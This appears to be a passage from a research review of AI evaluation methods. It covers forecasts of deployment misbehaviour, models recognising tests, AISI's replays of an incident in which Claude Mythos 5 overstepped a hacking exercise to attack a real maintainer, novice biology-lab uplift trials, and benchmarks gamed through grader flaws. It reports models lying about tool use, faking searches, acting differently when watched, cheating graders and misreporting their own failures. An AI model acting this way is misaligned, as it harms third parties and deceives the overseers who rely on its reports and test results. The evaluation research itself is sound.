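The simulation can also reveal risks that nobody knew to test for, an advantage these figures don't reflect. According to Yu and colleagues, 81% of safety benchmarks test only for known risks. GPT-5.1 introduced a new one called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have found it before release. This is limited evidence that the audit would catch the next new risk, because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour and was found in hindsight.

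### Forecasts against no change

The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rates. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
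| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The prediction in the first row is impressive. Lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%, an estimate OpenAI could not have gotten from any benchmark score.

The forecast in the last row failed badly. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted, so in a million replies OpenAI would have expected 17 cases and seen 352. A forecast that simply repeated GPT-5.2's rate would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

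Over all 20 categories, the simulation did no better than assuming no change. Its forecast was better in 11 categories and worse in nine. Williams and colleagues had announced in advance that they would compare the two methods by log-loss, which is lower for better forecasts, and the simulation's average log-loss was slightly higher. The test gave p = 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would look at least this good by chance about two times in three. An earlier version of the analysis had put the simulation ahead on average, but it used a mistyped rate for fabricated facts. The researchers found and reported the mistake, although correcting it weakened their case.

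The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one. If little has changed, the simulation's errors are larger than the change it is meant to detect. A developer who has only the forecast can't be sure how much the model's behavior has changed.

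The comparison with adversarial prompts favored the simulation, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI registered its first forecasts before releasing GPT-5.4, and those did not clearly beat the adversarial prompts (p = 0.13). The team improved the simulation after the release but before looking at the outcomes, and the final analysis gives p = 0.047. The researchers say this result should not count as confirmation because they corrected an error after seeing the outcomes.

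To find the source of the errors, they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same, so any gap between the new replies and the real ones must have come from the simulation. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. If the simulation had copied the working environment perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the gap arose because the simulation used different software to generate replies. The team has since replaced that software, and if the suspicion is right, the next forecasts should be noticeably better.

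### Why a high correlation is not calibration

Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. A high correlation means that the points lie close to a rising straight line, but the forecasts can still be far from the real rates. If the forecasts for three behaviours were 1, 10 and 100 per 100,000 and the real rates were 21, 210 and 2,100, the correlation would be exactly 1 even though every forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

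A high correlation is also easy to get when some categories are much more common than others. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000, so anyone who knew that models fabricate facts far more often than they praise extremists could make forecasts that correlate well with them. The published figures for GPT-5.4 alone give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates without any forecasting.

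Calibration requires the stated rates to be right. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were too low in 12 of the 20 categories and too high in seven. On geometric average, they were too low by a factor of about 1.5. A link function could remove that average error by multiplying every forecast by 1.5, but it would still leave the forecast for calculator hacking too low by a factor of 14. It would also raise the forecast for concealing uncertainty, which was already too high, to about twice the real rate.

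Fifteen of the 20 individual forecasts were nevertheless within a factor of two, compared with 13 of the forecasts that assumed no change. That may be accurate enough for a company deciding how many people it needs to review a certain kind of complaint. But nothing indicated that the calculator-hacking forecast was less reliable than the others.

### What the comparison leaves out

The forecasts and the real rates both come from a filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, anything sent through other companies' software or OpenAI's coding tool, and temporary chats, which someone planning a crime might well prefer. Because OpenAI used the same filter before and after release, even a perfect match would not show whether the forecasts hold for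 the excluded traffic. A harm that occurs once in ten million conversations is also unlikely to appear in a sample of one million, so the method complements techniques for rare harms rather than replacing them.

GPT-5 Thinking graded both sets of replies, which makes the comparison consistent but also hides the grader's errors. These errors matter for the same reasons as in attack success rates. If the grader misses half of all cases both times, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly while the true rate is twice as high. False alarms can also make a bad forecast look good. Suppose the simulation produces 1 real case per 100,000 replies and actual use produces 10, but the grader wrongly flags another 20 per 100,000 each time. The researchers would see rates of 21 and 30, so a tenfold error would look like a 1.4-fold error. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier reports, so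 errors this large may be unlikely for common behaviours, but even a tiny rate of false alarms would matter for categories with fewer than five cases per 100,000.

Outsiders can't repeat the study on OpenAI's private data, so Williams and colleagues also tried it with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the method correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is better than one might expect, given how much people's use of chatbots has changed since 2023. It suggests independent testers could make rough forecasts, at least for ordinary chat.

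### Models that recognise tests

A test with realistic requests can still give misleading rates if the model recognises it as a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of records from traditional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, often because the user was trying out the model or doing homework.

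A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In tests of whether models act against their developers' wishes, the model said it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In the simulated deployment, all the measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. This similarity is the best argument for replaying real conversations, and it holds even where the forecasts were poor.

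How much awareness distorts a measured rate depends on what the model does when it suspects a test:

measured rate = (1 − a) × u + a × v

The misbehavior rate measured in a test is (1 − *a*)*u* + *av*, where *a* is the share of runs in which the model believes it is in a test, *u* is how often it misbehaves when it doesn't believe this, and *v* is how often it misbehaves when it does. Suppose a model believes it is in a test in 90% of runs. If it never misbehaves in those runs and misbehaves in 10% of the others, the measured rate is 1%. But the belief can also raise the rate, because a model that thinks the people in a scenario are fictional may see no reason to avoid harming them. If it misbehaves in 50% of the runs it believes are tests, and the other figures stay the same, the measured rate is 46%.

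### The replays of the July incident

Both distortions appear in work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that it tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. The model went outside the exercise and tried to plant malicious code in a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

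That 21% comes from real events but doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use, because the public versions of such models have safeguards that AISI had turned off. The institute wanted to know why the model had done it and whether other models would do the same. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with another program simulating the internet's responses, so that nothing the models did could affect anyone.

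During the incident, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", so the researchers rewrote the model's summary of its earlier work to include more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 changes, the model still attacked in every run they observed. After about four changes, though, it would usually say, if asked, that an attack would be out of bounds and harm a real person. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The model would have scored well on a benchmark of questions about right and wrong in the same situation where it misbehaved.

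Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same type. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
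| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom are not equally reassuring. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it shouldn't attack, while GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so GPT-5.5's rate might rise where attacking is easier.

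The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less. They also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, though it did so in 45% when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better behaviour rather than better recognition of tests.

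For test recognition alone to explain the drop to 0.3%, the formula implies that Mythos 5.1 would have to suspect a test in about 99.5% of runs, assuming it never attacked when suspicious and otherwise attacked as readily as Mythos 5. That share is so high that some of the improvement is probably real. It is still conceivable, because GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all traditional tests when asked, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down. The AI Security Institute gave a similar warning in April about tests of whether models sabotage safety research.

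Among OpenAI's models, by contrast, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's output correctly identified the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra might behave better with real people at stake, so its rate in use could be lower than 32%. These figures therefore shouldn't be used to rank it against Mythos 5.1, because suspicion may have raised GPT-6 Astra's rate and lowered Mythos 5.1's.

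In its own replication, Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying those results to the real world because the models were right. But in the July incident, Mythos 5 said much the same about real people, which is a reason not to discount such behaviour too quickly. If a model can convince itself that real people are part of an exercise, how it treats simulated people is relevant to how it might treat real ones. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right for deciding whether a model has a problem, but it doesn't make 32% an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra would attack someone in use.

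More convincing simulations would help with both distortions. Williams and colleagues worked on this with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using the company's coding tool. A language model simulated the computer, with access to the original record, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past responses. When GPT-5.4 was asked which of two records was real, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked those aids, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated record only 11.6% of the time.

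AISI's replays of the July incident also drew on the original records, but GPT-6 Astra identified them as simulations so often that the researchers left it out of that part of the study. A newer model may detect a simulation that GPT-5.4 does not, so testers will have to recheck a simulation's realism with each model they test.

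## Whether capability scores predict what people can do with a model

Governments worry about high scores on biology and hacking tests mainly because of what people might do with the models. But a model can behave exactly the same in a test as in use and still be of little help, because the user has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the advice. The most useful studies therefore record what people achieved with a model, or whether its work was good enough to use.

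### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI.

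Participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The graders didn't know which group each sample came from. The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

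| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79 (0.24 to 2.62)** |

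Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it. This is good evidence against a very large benefit but weak evidence against a moderate one, because the interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate to a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Since far fewer people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

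AI may still have helped with parts of the work. The AI group finished growing cells about six days sooner on average. More of them also succeeded at this task, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the others (p = 0.025). But with five tasks to compare, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 12% of the time. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but people usually had to pass one step to reach the next, so an early lead would carry over to later steps.

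After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They treat 2.62 as a likely limit on how much these models help with one task. The limit for a whole project could be higher. If five successive, independent steps each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold.

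### What the benchmarks had suggested

The researchers chose these models for their strong results on biology benchmarks. One of those benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of questions about practical problems in virology experiments. Its developers reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3, which participants in the trial could use, answered 43.8% of the questions correctly. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

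Anyone who read that score as a measure of how much o3 would help would have expected a large effect, as subject experts and skilled forecasters did. They predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The trial suggests a true rate between 2% and 13% for the AI group, so the 27% forecast was much too high. But their prediction that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely is within the trial's interval for that ratio.

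Hong and colleagues suggest that because experts write the questions, benchmarks overstate how much models help novices. A novice may not know the technical terms an expert would use, or recognise a bad answer. This probably mattered most in assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. The AI group sent their first requests for supplies sooner than the internet group, but were no quicker to send correct ones.

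The participants may also have used the models poorly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used AI more weren't clearly better at growing cells, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an advantage.

The laboratory trial compared having AI with not having it, so it can't show whether models with higher scores help more. A smaller trial that Anthropic reported in 2025 compared two models. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The plans' average marks were 25% without AI, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with the more capable Claude Opus 4, though each group had only about ten people. Participants in the laboratory trial could use both models, which suggests that help with planning doesn't directly lead to success in the laboratory.

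### Later models and skilled users

The models have improved a great deal since the trial. Epoch AI puts o3 at 147 on its capability index, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra. By the rough rule that 5 points double the time horizon, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks about 14 times as long as o3 can. Nobody can calculate from these figures how many novices would complete the core tasks with GPT-6 Astra. As with the two link functions that agreed at low scores and diverged at high ones, results at 147 can't show which curve is right at 166.

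The trial also had no skilled users, who might have caught the wrong DNA sequences and benefited from the rest of the advice. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder with or without AI.

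Hacking is different because a model can do much of the work itself, so the user's skill matters less. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% on the CyberGym benchmark, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 83%. Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, cites a comparison in which Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits for a version of Firefox and Mythos Preview produced 181, about 90 times as many. The count depends on how many attempts each model made, and many of the 181 may use the same few flaws, so Mythos Preview isn't necessarily 90 times as dangerous. But the comparison shows that a small rise in a benchmark score can accompany a large rise in what a model can do.

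### Models with equal scores

If a capability score predicted usefulness well, two models with the same score should be about equally useful. Epoch AI tested this on its own work, which includes designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles. Its staff graded each result against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work.

In the October edition, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. They were within two points of each other on the index. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) tested their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor and 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two new models roughly tie on the index.

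This can happen partly because the index averages over different abilities. GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by two points overall, but in Lee's breakdown by subject it trails by three on software engineering, 164 to 167. The index also covers only abilities that benchmarks test, which leaves out much of the judgement in Epoch AI's work. In October, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too low a limit on answer length, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

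The 17-point gap may also be partly luck, since the October edition had only 11 tasks. If the November edition had about as many, and the gap between the two models typically varied by 40 points from task to task, chance alone would produce an average gap of at least 17 points about one time in six. In another test based on real work, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but found it bad at software engineering. Which of the two models does better therefore seems to depend on the work, and we can't tell from either test which would be more useful to a criminal.

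The 65% is easy to misread because it includes partial marks. None of the six models met Epoch AI's standard on any task in November. A model can earn high partial marks and still finish few tasks. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. A model with a 65% chance on each requirement would meet all ten about 1% of the time, and one with an 82% chance would do so about 14% of the time. The first model could still be useful to someone able to fix its mistakes, which is another reason that skilled users may gain more than novices.

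Epoch AI also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. This keeps the test difficult, but it means the average score could stay at 65% for years while models took over more and more of the work.

Large differences between models seem to carry over to real work. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of paid freelance projects on which an AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best system scored 2.5% when the index began. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Part of the rise comes from better software around the models, but newer and more capable models are clearly completing more work that a client would accept. A capability score may therefore track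 progress over a year fairly well but be a poor guide to which of two current models is more useful.

### High scores without doing the tasks

All of this assumes that a high score means the model did the tasks. In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that a program could solve no tasks and still score 100% on six benchmarks for AI agents, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on an eighth. The Berryville Institute's report mentions the result, and *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) gives the figures.

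According to a commentary by harryfloyd, the same seven kinds of scoring flaw recurred across the eight benchmarks, and three caused most of the problems. Some benchmarks ran the agent and the grading program in the same environment, where the agent could interfere with its own grade. Others left the answers in files the agent could read, or checked that the agent had produced some output but not that it was correct. The designers had assumed that agents would try to do the tasks honestly.

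This doesn't show that any particular model got its score by exploiting these flaws. Testers have to read the records of a model's runs to find that out, as METR did when it caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating. Exploits can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model solves 50 of 100 tasks, while another solves 40 and exploits flaws in the grader to get credit for 30 more. The second model scores 70 and ranks higher, although it solved fewer tasks.

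Some repairs are simple, such as running the grader where the agent can't reach it. The Berkeley team built a scanner called BenchJack that looks for these flaws before a benchmark is published. Another group offers a 43-item checklist, based on 17 agent benchmarks, that covers whether the tasks require the intended ability and whether a pass means the agent completed the task (ddkang, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*). Epoch AI has also begun reviewing benchmarks. Of the eight it recently reviewed, it graded one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and the other four had published too little information to judge (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

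Repairing a benchmark makes its future scores more trustworthy, but they can't be compared with its old ones. If a model's score falls from 80% to 50% after a repair, the model is as capable as before, but analysts need to redo any risk forecasts they based on the old scores.

### High scores and no catastrophe

Some critics think the scores must overstate the danger because models with very high hacking scores have existed for months without causing an obvious disaster. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives other possible explanations for the lack of an obvious disaster in a post about Mythos Preview. Safeguards may be working, most break-ins may still be undetected, criminals may be slow to adopt new tools, or Mythos Preview may be so far ahead that attackers have nothing comparable.

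Safeguards are a plausible explanation because testers usually switch them off when measuring dangerous capabilities. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI offers Astra's most dangerous hacking abilities only through a limited-access programme, while Fable 5.1 passes suspicious hacking and biology requests to a weaker model. A criminal using the public versions therefore doesn't get the model that was tested.

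The lack of a catastrophe should change people's minds more if they expected one soon. As with Righetti's epidemic estimates, a short period without a catastrophe does little to distinguish a yearly risk of 10% from one of 1%. But if someone had predicted an average of one catastrophe a month, the chance of eight months without any would be about 1 in 3,000. The critics' argument therefore counts against the most alarming claims but hardly against moderate ones. Wiblin himself withdraws his April description of Mythos Preview as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth".

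His explanations also have a weakness, because someone could use safeguards or undetected attacks to explain away any number of quiet years. The claim that the models are dangerous would then be as hard to refute as the security claims that Herley criticised. Tests that don't depend on a disaster can help. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of reports on flaws that it says Mythos Preview found but that nobody had yet fixed. When it releases the reports, anyone can check that they match the fingerprints, and software makers can judge whether the flaws were serious. This tests what the model can find, but not how much harm criminals would do with it.

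Lesser harms would also show up sooner than catastrophes. A reader who works on detecting attacks comments under Wiblin's post that a model can do serious damage without being able to break into everything. If it speeds up each stage of an ordinary attack, overworked defenders have less time to respond. Researchers could look for this in records of how long intruders take to reach valuable data.

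The safeguards explanation should weaken as downloadable models improve, because users can remove the safeguards from them. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 the best of these models scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier, around when Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations. A quiet 2027 would therefore be better evidence for the critics than a quiet 2026, although defenders will also have had longer to fix the flaws that such models can find.
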